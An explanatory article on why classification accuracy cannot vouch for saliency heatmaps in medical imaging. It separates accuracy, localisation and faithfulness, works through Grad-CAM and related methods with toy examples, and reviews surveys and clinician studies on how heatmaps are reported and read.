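# Reporting faithfulness and localisation metrics alongside classification accuracy when saliency heatmaps are shown

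## What do accuracy and a saliency heatmap each measure?

An image classifier is a computer program that takes an image and gives a score to each label on a fixed list, such as the names of the diseases a chest X-ray might show. Researchers who publish one usually report its accuracy, which is how often its labels are right on images not used in training. They also print a few saliency heatmaps as evidence of what the classifier bases its labels on. A saliency heatmap is a colour overlay that shows how much each part of an image mattered to the classifier's output, according to a given method. Most of the research on whether heatmaps are good evidence comes from medical imaging, where they are common and where radiologists have outlined the diseased region on many public images.

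### From pixels to a label

Many of these classifiers are convolutional networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the standard design. Each layer slides a set of learned filters over the output of the layer below, sets negative responses to zero, and often keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. Early filters respond to edges and colours, while late ones respond to things like dog faces or whole keyboards. The grids get coarser in later layers.

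Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network of this kind, a DenseNet-121, on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. The network takes an X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels, and its last convolutional block produces 1,024 feature maps of 10 × 10 cells each. The network averages each map to a single number, and a final layer computes a weighted sum of the 1,024 averages for each of 14 findings. Each sum is a logit, a raw score that can be any real number. The sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts a logit $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 2 becomes 0.88. (Where labels exclude one another, designers use the softmax function, which makes the class probabilities add up to 1.) Someone must then choose a threshold to turn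 each probability into a yes or a no.

Accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's yes or no is right. It misleads easily when a finding is rare. In the NIH test set, 276 of 21,834 X-rays carry the label "pneumonia", so a program that always answered "no" would be 98.7% accurate. Medical papers therefore tend to report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true cases that the classifier catches against its rate of false alarms at every score threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. A perfect classifier gets 1, while chance gives 0.5, as would the always-no program.

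AUROC does not depend on how common the finding is. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, highlights this as a strength for comparisons between datasets. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. When Chapagai and colleagues tested their DenseNet on X-rays from Stanford Hospital, its AUROC for pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) was still 0.83, but at the threshold they had tuned on NIH data it detected under 1% of the cases. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) defends AUROC but adds that no AUROC value shows that a model is useful.

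Accuracy and AUROC are both calculated from the true label of each image and the classifier's score for it. Neither calculation uses the location in the image that gave rise to the score.

### How a heatmap comes about

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced what has become one of the most common methods in radiology. Grad-CAM takes a trained network, one image and one class $c$. It runs the image forward and keeps the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, which Selvaraju and colleagues chose as the best compromise between meaningful patterns and spatial detail. It then runs backward from the logit $y^c$ to find a gradient for every cell of every map, that is, how fast the logit would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over the cells of a map, numbered from $n = 1$ to $Z$, gives one weight per map:

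$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{n=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_n}$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero (the operation called ReLU):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

A toy network has two feature maps of two cells each. The first map has weight 0.5 and values 4 and 0; the second has weight −1 and values 1 and 3. The weighted sum is 1 in the left cell and −3 in the right. After the ReLU, the heatmap values are 1 and 0, so strong evidence against the class in the right cell looks the same as no evidence.

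In the last step, upsampling, software stretches the small grid to the size of the image and lays it over the picture in colour. It fills in the values between cells by interpolation, which produces the smooth contours. The DenseNet above has a 10 × 10 grid, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues used 14 × 14 grids. A map this coarse can show a region of the lung but cannot trace the edge of a small nodule.

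In a network that averages its feature maps and then applies a single linear layer, as DenseNet does, the cells of the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU add up exactly to the logit minus a constant, apart from a scaling factor. Chapagai and colleagues therefore describe the map as a rearrangement of the evidence in the class score, not an independent measurement of the decision. This exact relationship holds for cells in the final feature maps, not for pixels. Each cell draws on a much wider patch of the image than the square beneath it, because the earlier convolutions mix in information from neighbouring cells.

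The other methods that recur in this literature start from different ideas of what it is for a part of an image to matter.

- **Input gradients.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, take the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel and use its absolute size as the saliency. A high value marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot, which need not be a pixel that the present score rests on.
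- **Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline, for images usually a black one, fade the real image in, and accumulate each pixel's gradient along the way. Multiplied by the pixel's total change, these values sum to the difference between the network's output on the image and its output on the baseline.
- **Occlusion.** Zeiler and Fergus slide a grey square over the image and record the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but left the ball in view, the top label changed to "tennis ball".
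- **LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the image into patches of similar pixels, grey out random sets of patches, and record the classifier's output each time. They then fit a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and read each patch's saliency off its coefficient.
- **SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrow the Shapley value from game theory: reveal the parts of the input one at a time, note how much the expected output changes as each arrives, and average over all possible orders. The exact sum is out of reach for an image, so in practice software estimates it from samples.

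These methods can disagree. Chapagai and colleagues scored how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest. For DenseNet, the scores from Grad-CAM and SHAP had rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, but LIME's correlation with either was between 0.06 and 0.45. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as what replaces a missing part of the image, and conclude that no method is free of assumptions. A prediction therefore has no single heatmap, because the result depends on the method and its settings, such as the layer used for Grad-CAM or the black baseline used for Integrated Gradients.

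### One X-ray, three questions

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on later X-rays. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, includes pneumothorax classifiers that relied on the drain in its list of failures. The drain is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but is not the evidence the classifier is supposed to use.

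An X-ray might show an air pocket at the top of the left lung and a drain lower down. If a classifier gives pneumothorax a probability of 0.93 and the label is also pneumothorax, accuracy counts the prediction as correct and measures nothing else about it.

Suppose the heatmap highlights the air pocket, which a radiologist has outlined as the reference region. Localisation is how well the heatmap overlaps that region, and here the overlap is good. The heatmap is also plausible, meaning that it convinces a person who looks at it. Faithfulness is how well the heatmap's ranking of regions matches their actual effect on the classifier's output under a stated intervention. Measuring it requires altering the image and running the classifier again. Say that painting over the pocket lowers the probability from 0.93 to 0.90, while painting over the drain lowers it to 0.35 (the figures are invented).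 The heatmap is then unfaithful despite being plausible and localising well, because it ranks the pocket above the more influential drain.

If the heatmap instead highlights the drain, localisation is poor and a radiologist would find the picture odd, but the heatmap correctly ranks the regions by their influence on the prediction. It is also more useful than the first heatmap because it reveals that the classifier relies on the drain and may fail on patients who have not yet been treated. The classifier's prediction and accuracy are the same in both cases.

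*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, defines faithfulness more broadly, as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Nobody has a record of that process to compare a heatmap with, so researchers who want to measure faithfulness use interventions. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness in terms of interventions and stresses that the result depends on which one is used. For example, painting a region grey may lead to different rankings than blurring it.

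Measuring the three properties also requires different data. Accuracy requires labels and the classifier's scores. Localisation requires a heatmap and an outline, but the classifier isn't needed once the heatmap exists. Faithfulness requires the heatmap and the classifier, but no outline or correct label, so a heatmap can be perfectly faithful to a wrong prediction. Collecting more data for one measurement therefore won't provide the other two. On the NIH test set, Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet had an average AUROC of 0.847, and the peak of its Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologist's box for 48.7% of the 191 findings that had one. These figures are on different scales, and neither measures faithfulness. We also can't tell from the 48.7% why the other peaks missed. The classifier may have used something outside the box, or Grad-CAM may have misplaced what it used. Sundararajan and colleagues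 found it hard to separate errors of the model from errors of the explanation method with any empirical test they could think of.

### The usual layout of a paper

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) presented one of the most widely used chest X-ray datasets, and many other papers share its layout. A table gives AUROCs for five findings, each with a 95% confidence interval. The test set had 500 patients, and the reference was the majority vote of five radiologists. The final model reached 0.97 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and 0.85 for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). The paper also plots the model's performance against that of three other radiologists.

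The paper then has one paragraph on Grad-CAM and a figure with two patients. One has fluid around both lungs. The other has pulmonary edema that two radiologists had missed, which makes it an atypical case. In the captions, Irvin and colleagues write that the model "localizes" the effusions and "correctly localizes" the edema. The network design and input size match the NIH example above, so each overlay would be a stretched grid of 10 × 10 cells. The final model combines many saved versions of the network, and the paper does not specify which of them the heatmaps come from.

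When Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM, they scored its localisation and compared its maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.254, better than the rival methods they tried but far below 1. These scores do not carry over to a new X-ray classifier, because they came from everyday photographs and other networks. Irvin and colleagues report no overlap with an outline and no test that removes the highlighted region, though their paper is about a dataset and the heatmaps are a small part of it. Their use of "correctly" rests on how the picture looks, which is a judgement of plausibility, and it applies to two patients, whereas the AUROCs cover 500.

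## Why can high accuracy not vouch for a heatmap?

An AUROC of 0.97 does not show that a classifier relies on the right evidence, or that the heatmap beside it shows the evidence the classifier uses. Classifiers with equal accuracy can use different parts of the image, and classifiers with the same output on every possible image can still have different heatmaps. Different saliency methods also produce different heatmaps for the same classifier, and its accuracy is the same whichever one the paper prints.

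### Two classifiers with the same score

In a hypothetical dataset, each image is divided into four equal regions. Region A contains the lesion if the patient has one. Region D contains any hospital marker, such as a metal letter that a technician places beside the patient. Regions B and C are background. Every positive image has both the lesion and the marker, and no negative image has either. Model 1 gives the disease a probability of 0.90 if A contains the lesion and 0.10 if it does not. Model 2 applies the same rule to the marker in D.

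The two models give the same probability for every image in the dataset. Both have an AUROC of 1 and, at a threshold of 0.5, an accuracy of 100%. Testing on more images of this kind would not separate them, and neither would any other measure that uses only outputs and labels. Telling them apart requires changing the images. The table gives each model's output for a positive image with one region replaced by background.

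| Region painted over | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A (lesion) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| D (marker) | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Suppose two papers, one on each model, each print a heatmap with region A in red. Both papers report the same accuracy and both heatmaps cover the lesion exactly, but only the heatmap for Model 1 is faithful. The one for Model 2 misleads in the same way as a heatmap that highlights the air pocket when the classifier relies on the chest drain.

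Ordinary training can produce this kind of ambiguity. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compares networks that differ only in the random seed used in training. The networks performed equally well on ordinary test images, but their performance differed substantially on stress tests, such as corrupted images. The paper reports similar problems in two medical imaging models designed for real-world use. These tests compared outputs, but Poudel and Veksler (2026) compared heatmaps in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*. They found that the predictions of three lung CT classifiers correlated at about 0.99, while their LIME maps correlated below 0.26. They don't report how much LIME varies between runs on one network, so some of that gap may be sampling noise.

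Models 1 and 2 also illustrate a theorem from *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete when equally good models use those features differently. A faithful ranking puts A above D for Model 1 and D above A for Model 2, but a stable ranking must stay the same across equally good models. Leaving A and D unranked avoids the conflict but gives up completeness, which requires the ranking to order every pair of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which has its own impossibility result for correlated features, recommends scoring such features as a group. That would not help here, because a shared score for A and D would hide whether the model uses the lesion or the marker. A heatmap therefore applies only to the trained network it was made from, and a team that retrains its classifier needs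 new heatmaps even if the accuracy stays the same.

### Same probabilities, different gradients

Models 1 and 2 at least behave differently once someone edits an image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that two classifiers can agree on every possible image and still have different gradients. Their result concerns softmax, which turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ into probabilities. Add the same function $g$ of the image to every logit. Each exponential then gains the factor $e^{g}$, which cancels:

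$$\frac{e^{f_i+g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j+g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{f_i}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{f_j}} = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Adding the same function of the input, $g(x)$, to every logit of a softmax classifier leaves all the probabilities unchanged, along with every performance measure that depends on them. But it changes the gradient of logit $i$ from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be any differentiable function.

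Suppose a classifier takes a two-pixel image $(x_1, x_2)$ and outputs the logits $2x_1$ and $0$. At the image $(1,1)$ the logits are 2 and 0, so the first class has probability $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.881$. The gradient of the first logit is $(2,0)$, so an input-gradient heatmap correctly gives all the saliency to the first pixel. Adding $10x_2$ to both logits changes them to 12 and 10 but leaves the probability at 0.881. The second pixel still has no influence on the prediction, because changing it moves both logits by the same amount. But the gradient of the first logit is now $(2,10)$, so the heatmap gives the second pixel five times the saliency of the first.

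The problem disappears if the heatmap explains an output that the shift does not change. One such output is the probability, whose gradient at $(1,1)$ is $(0.21, 0)$ for both versions of the classifier. Another is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, whose gradient is $(-0.24, 0)$ for both if the first class is the true one. The difference between the two logits also works, because $g$ cancels. Classifiers with a separate sigmoid for each finding, like the chest X-ray DenseNet described earlier, do not have this problem. Each sigmoid probability determines its logit, so adding anything to the logit changes the prediction.

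Standard Grad-CAM computes its heatmap from a logit. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a demonstration on VGG19, a network trained on everyday photographs, with heatmaps computed at the last convolutional layer. After the network was deliberately altered, the heatmaps computed from logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner, whatever the class, while those computed from probabilities did not change.

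Nobody adds such a function to an ordinary classifier on purpose, but Srinivas and Fleuret still found it puzzling that ordinary gradients look as sensible as they do. They proposed that the logits also act as an implicit model of what images in each class look like, and that the gradients reflect this model. To test the idea, they trained versions of a small network to strengthen or weaken this implicit model. Strengthening it made the gradients better at finding pixels that could be removed with little harm to accuracy. The strengthened network had better gradients than the ordinary one by this measure, even though it classified fewer test images correctly (72.2% compared with 78.0%).

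Explaining the loss instead of a logit only partly solves the problem. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a small, rapid ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. This changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$, but can change its gradient by as much as $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, those limits are 0.001 and 10. The gradient of the loss is also close to zero when a classifier is nearly certain, so noise can easily dominate it. Probabilities are not the best choice for every method either. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that methods in the Grad-CAM family tended to do better with probabilities, while those that integrate gradients along a path did better with logits.

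### One classifier, several maps

Even for the same network and output, the explanation can depend on the method used. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed. They counted it as disagreement when methods gave different top features, ranked features in a different order, or gave them different signs. They did not expect the raw values to match, since each method uses its own scale.

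Krishna and colleagues then measured agreement among six methods on tabular data, text and images. For images, they used 1,449 pictures and a ResNet-18, a network that labels 69.8% of photographs correctly in a standard 1,000-class test. LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, scored whole segments of each picture, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The gradient methods scored single pixels, and the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, was 0.001. The high correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP offers limited reassurance, because similar methods can agree and both be wrong. These two both fit a linear model to the network's outputs for altered copies of a picture, and here they used the same segments.

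Two methods can also disagree when both are correct. Sarpong and Commey give the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises steeply from 0 and then flattens out. At $x = 1$ its gradient is only 0.034, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 assigns the feature 0.993. Both numbers are correct because a slight further increase in $x$ would hardly change the output, but the rise from 0 to 1 produced nearly all of it. Sarpong and Commey therefore advise calling a disagreement substantive only after checking that both methods explain the same output in the same units, use the same baseline, treat missing features alike and have used enough samples. By that standard, much of the gap between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad is to be expected. The gap still matters because readers of a printed heatmap will usually take either one as "what the model used".

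Practitioners have no agreed way of choosing between conflicting explanations. In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, 14 participants said they encountered such conflicts in their own work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite algorithm, and five had no way of resolving the conflict. Only two proposed measuring something like faithfulness. When participants had to choose between two conflicting explanations, they often said they chose one because it fitted their intuition better, which favours plausible explanations.

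The choice of method can also change which network seems to have the better heatmaps. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three chest X-ray classifiers to AUCs above 0.99 and measured how much their heatmaps changed during fine-tuning, the last stage of training. They used only the 2,430 X-rays that all three networks labelled correctly both before and after fine-tuning. They scored stability as the area shared by the regions highlighted before and after, divided by the total area the two regions covered. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 was more stable than DenseNet201 (0.78 against 0.70), but with Grad-CAM++, which like LayerCAM is a relative of Grad-CAM, the order reversed (0.64 against 0.69). The third network, a ResNet, came last with both methods. Anyone who had tried only one method would have credited the result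 to the network. Stability also doesn't establish faithfulness, because a heatmap can be consistently wrong.

### What the mathematics rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that two of the most attractive mathematical properties of a saliency method, completeness and linearity, are not enough to guarantee a faithful heatmap. A method is complete if its saliencies add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if the saliencies for a sum of two models equal the sums of the saliencies for each model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

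Suppose someone sees only the saliencies and wants to know how the output responds to changes in a feature within some neighbourhood of the image, for instance whether it goes up or down. No rule for reading the saliencies is guaranteed to beat random guessing if the theorem's two further conditions also hold. The first is that the baseline puts some weight outside that neighbourhood. The second, which neural networks easily meet, is that the set of possible models is rich enough for any behaviour inside the neighbourhood to continue outside it in straight-line pieces.

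Two single-input models show why. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. The first model's output is $0.8x$. The second model's output rises linearly from 0 to 1.0 at $x = 0.9$, then falls, passing through 0.8 at $x = 1$. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 0.8 at the input, so any complete method gives the input a saliency of 0.8 in both models. This saliency reflects the total change from the baseline, so it doesn't show that slightly increasing the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

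This worst-case result proves that misleading models exist, but not that a typical X-ray classifier is one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues did also find near-chance results in experiments on image data. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, which are not complete and do give the direction of very small changes. Grad-CAM is not complete in general either, but that is no evidence that it works. Sarpong and Commey cite the theorem as proof that methods must disagree. That is a looser claim than the theorem's, which is about how much a single method can reveal. Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. For example, to find out whether the marker matters, one can paint over it and run the classifier again.

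Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it leaves a simpler set of possible functions than the prediction alone does. A gradient always rules out some functions, but if the model could be any differentiable function, those that remain are as complex as before. Gradients become informative if the model is known to have small gradients and low curvature, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood of the input. High accuracy guarantees neither condition, because a ripple like the one above can leave every label unchanged. The proofs concern tabular data, but they note a parallel in image research, where networks trained to be robust often have more readable gradients.

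### Where accuracy does help

Accuracy is still relevant to a heatmap because readers need it to judge whether the classifier is worth explaining. If a classifier performs at chance, even a perfectly faithful heatmap only shows what drives outputs that carry no information about the disease. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, reports an accuracy of 0.57 across three classes and an AUROC of 0.81 for malignant cases, explicitly as context for its heatmaps.

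Accuracy can even prove that a classifier uses a particular feature, if no other cue could produce the score. Suppose we add the marker to the four-region images by coin toss, regardless of disease. Model 2's accuracy then drops to 50%, while Model 1's stays at 100%. Any classifier that reaches 100% on these images must be using the lesion, because nothing else in them predicts the label. This inference depends on the design of the test set. With real X-rays, one would have to rule out every other cue, from scanner type to patient position.

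Even then, the conclusion applies to the classifier, not its heatmap. If Model 1 computes its probabilities with softmax, adding the same steep function of region B's brightness to both logits would leave those probabilities unchanged. The model would still use the lesion and be 100% accurate, but a heatmap made from the gradient of either logit would highlight the background.

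## How often are heatmaps shown untested, and what do readers make of them?

A model's accuracy does not show whether its heatmaps are reliable, so researchers who publish heatmaps need to test them separately. A systematic review covering January 2016 to January 2021 found 490 studies of how accurately deep learning systems diagnosed disease from radiology images. Of these, 179 (37%) also used an explanation method, most often class activation mapping, the family that includes Grad-CAM. Only one of the 179 studies measured the quality of its explanations.

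### What the surveys counted

Computer scientists who invent explanation methods test them more often. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced such a method at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found quantitative evaluation in 58% of the papers and a user study in 22%, while 33% offered only examples. Over the period, the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly and the share with only examples fell. But many of the measurements had little to do with faithfulness. Of the roughly 180 papers that had any, 73 measured a single property, often "coherence" (agreement with what people already know or believe), which is close to plausibility.

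*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) provides a more recent count for medicine, covering 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024. Of these, 193 (52%) reported some validation of their explanations and 178 reported none. Among the 193, 104 relied on experts or users, 74 used mixed methods, 10 used quantitative metrics and 8 compared the explanations with clinical knowledge. These add up to 196 because the categories overlap.

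The two reviews' figures, 1 in 179 and 193 in 371, aren't directly comparable because the reviews counted different things. Fotopoulos left out studies that mentioned explainability only superficially, and many of those that remained ranked numerical features instead of producing heatmaps. Fotopoulos also counted expert opinion as validation, and the experts mostly judged whether an explanation looked reasonable. The quantitative metrics were usually measures such as AUC, which scored the model's predictions and not its explanations. If all 74 mixed-method studies had properly measured their explanations, they and the 10 quantitative ones would make up 23% of the total. The real share is probably much lower, because most of the 74 combined expert feedback with one other check, which in one of Fotopoulos's examples was the classifier's AUC.

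More researchers now ask clinicians to evaluate explanations. *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 68 studies from 2012 to 2021 that tried to make medical imaging models transparent, and only 3 had evaluated the result with its intended users. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Eleven of them appeared by the end of 2022, and 23 in 2025 alone.

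Across explainable AI as a whole, tests with people still seem rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database, found 18,254 papers on the subject, and could confirm a human evaluation in 128 of them (0.7%). This is far below the 22% that Nauta and colleagues found, partly because Suh and colleagues only read papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user test" or "human evaluation", and so missed studies described there in other words. They point out that even a tenfold undercount would mean only 7%. Of the papers they read that proposed a method without testing it on people, nearly all reported the algorithm's performance, and some added a few example outputs.

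Both counts of human studies are relevant to whether explanations help anyone, which the experiments below address. They provide little evidence about faithfulness, which is a separate question.

### How a few pictures persuade

Researchers usually choose which heatmaps to print, so even a poor method can supply a good figure. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, 48.7% of Grad-CAM maps peaked inside the radiologist's box. At that hit rate, someone who looks through ten heatmaps has a 99% chance of finding at least two hits to print. With a method that hits only 20% of the time, the chance is still 62%.

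Readers also know roughly where the disease should be, so a heatmap that highlights the right place looks like confirmation. Nauta and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and colleagues in which heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a classifier. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted may well take it as the reason for the label "bird", though the same outline would appear whatever the label was.

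Accuracy adds to the effect because an accurate classifier has often learned to use the relevant part of the image. Its heatmaps therefore tend to look sensible, and a reader may credit the saliency method with what the classifier did. Nauta and colleagues cite the argument that asking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" tests the classifier's accuracy, not the explanation's faithfulness. Reported accuracy can also make readers trust the heatmap more. A reader who has just seen an AUROC of 0.97 expects the classifier to have learned what the disease looks like, and a red patch over the lung seems to confirm it.

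### Four claims about one heatmap

In the earlier example of a pneumothorax and a chest drain, a paper could use a heatmap that highlights the air pocket to support any of four claims, each of which asks the reader to accept more than the one before:

1. The method highlighted this region. Anyone with the network, the image and the settings can confirm this by running the method again.
2. The model relied on this region. This is a claim about cause and effect, and it implies that altering the air pocket would change the output.
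3. The region is the diseased one. Confirming this takes a radiologist's outline or some other independent evidence of where the disease is.
4. The model reasons from valid evidence. For this to be true, the model must rely on the diseased region, and what it uses there must be a sign of the disease that holds for other patients too.

Whether a model relies on the highlighted region and whether that region is in the right place need separate evidence, and even both together would not prove that the model bases its predictions on valid evidence. For example, a chest drain often ends inside the air pocket, so a classifier that detects the tip of the drain relies on the outlined region for the wrong reason. A heatmap alone shows only what was highlighted, and only for the images in the figure.

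Some papers make all four claims in a few sentences. In *Utilizing artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of ocular surface squamous neoplasia*, Serbest Ceylanoglu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell cancerous and precancerous growths on the surface of the eye from benign ones in ultrasound images. The network had an accuracy of 74.3% and an AUROC of 0.83, and outperformed two trainee specialists. They made Grad-CAM maps but report no overlap score and no test that altered the images.

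Nevertheless, they write that the heatmaps "consistently highlighted" the regions with disease, which is a claim about location as well as highlighting. They add that echogenicity, or how strongly tissue reflects sound, seems to have been "a prominent feature utilized by the AI model", which is a claim about reliance. They also write that the model's focus "suggests it has learned to identify clinically meaningful features", which is a hedged version of the claim about valid evidence.

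The inference about echogenicity is the hardest to justify, because a Grad-CAM map shows where the saliency lies but not which property of the tissue produced it. A growth's thickness, shape and texture are in the same place as its brightness. Brightening or dimming the growth and running the classifier again would have been a more direct test. The highlighting may also be less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had cropped the images by hand to focus on the growths, and a blob in the middle of each picture might have landed on many of them too. Both example diagnoses in the results figure are correct, although the classifier was wrong about roughly a quarter of the images.

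Gu, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimised Deep Learning for Gastrointestinal Polyp Classification*, measured the entropy and concentration of their Grad-CAM heatmaps. They compared five networks on 5,000 images from inside the bowel, and the best reached 95.9% accuracy in cross-validation. All five tended to confuse dyed polyps that had been lifted for removal with the dyed margins left after removal. From the heatmap scores, Gu and colleagues concluded that attention "remained focused on relevant stained tissue" whether or not the prediction was right. They took this as a sign that the two classes really look alike.

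Entropy measures how spread out a heatmap is. If 70% of the saliency lies in one quarter of the image and 10% in each of the others, the entropy is the same whether the 70% covers the polyp or an empty corner. Such scores can therefore support the claim that a heatmap is "focused", but showing that it is focused "on relevant stained tissue" requires evidence about location.

### What people conclude from heatmaps

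In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that comes closest to reading a paper, asking people to judge a classifier from a handful of example heatmaps. The analysis included 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology. Each saw heatmaps from one of three methods, Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation (a gradient method whose maps mostly show edges). The classifier was a standard network for everyday photographs. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw three photographs from one class with their heatmaps. They then estimated how often the classifier was right for that class and predicted which of six more photographs it would label correctly.

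The participants had technical training, but with three heatmaps their estimates of a classifier's accuracy were wrong by 18 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the method. They also misjudged 37% to 40% of the individual photographs, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Yet before the main rounds, 96% had agreed that they understood how to evaluate a classifier with heatmaps, and their average satisfaction with the explanations was close to 4 out of 5. Grad-CAM led to somewhat better estimates than the other two methods, but participants did not trust it more or find it more satisfying. Every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment did not test whether people would have done better or worse with the photographs alone.

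A heatmap should be most useful when it helps readers spot a bad classifier. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this on hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a model's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. According to the magazine *The Hospitalist*, participants judged whether the patients in nine written cases of acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

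With the standard model and its explanations, the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. With the biased models it fell by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not reduce the harm, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study (2023). The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A heatmap that correctly reveals a shortcut prevents harm only if the person looking at it recognises the shortcut and acts on it.

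Later studies mostly find that heatmaps change opinions more than decisions. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust found that explanations increased it. Of the 34 that measured diagnostic decisions, 23 found an improvement, but some of them compared clinicians who had both a prediction and an explanation with clinicians who had neither. The prediction alone might account for the whole gain there.

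One experiment in the review measured the heatmap's effect separately from the prediction's. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first unaided, then with the AI's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant improvement, and 31% of the decisions they changed because of the explanations were changes for the worse or otherwise incorrect. In another study, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while treating real patients with suspected COVID-19, and they did not change their diagnoses. In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations made them less accurate.

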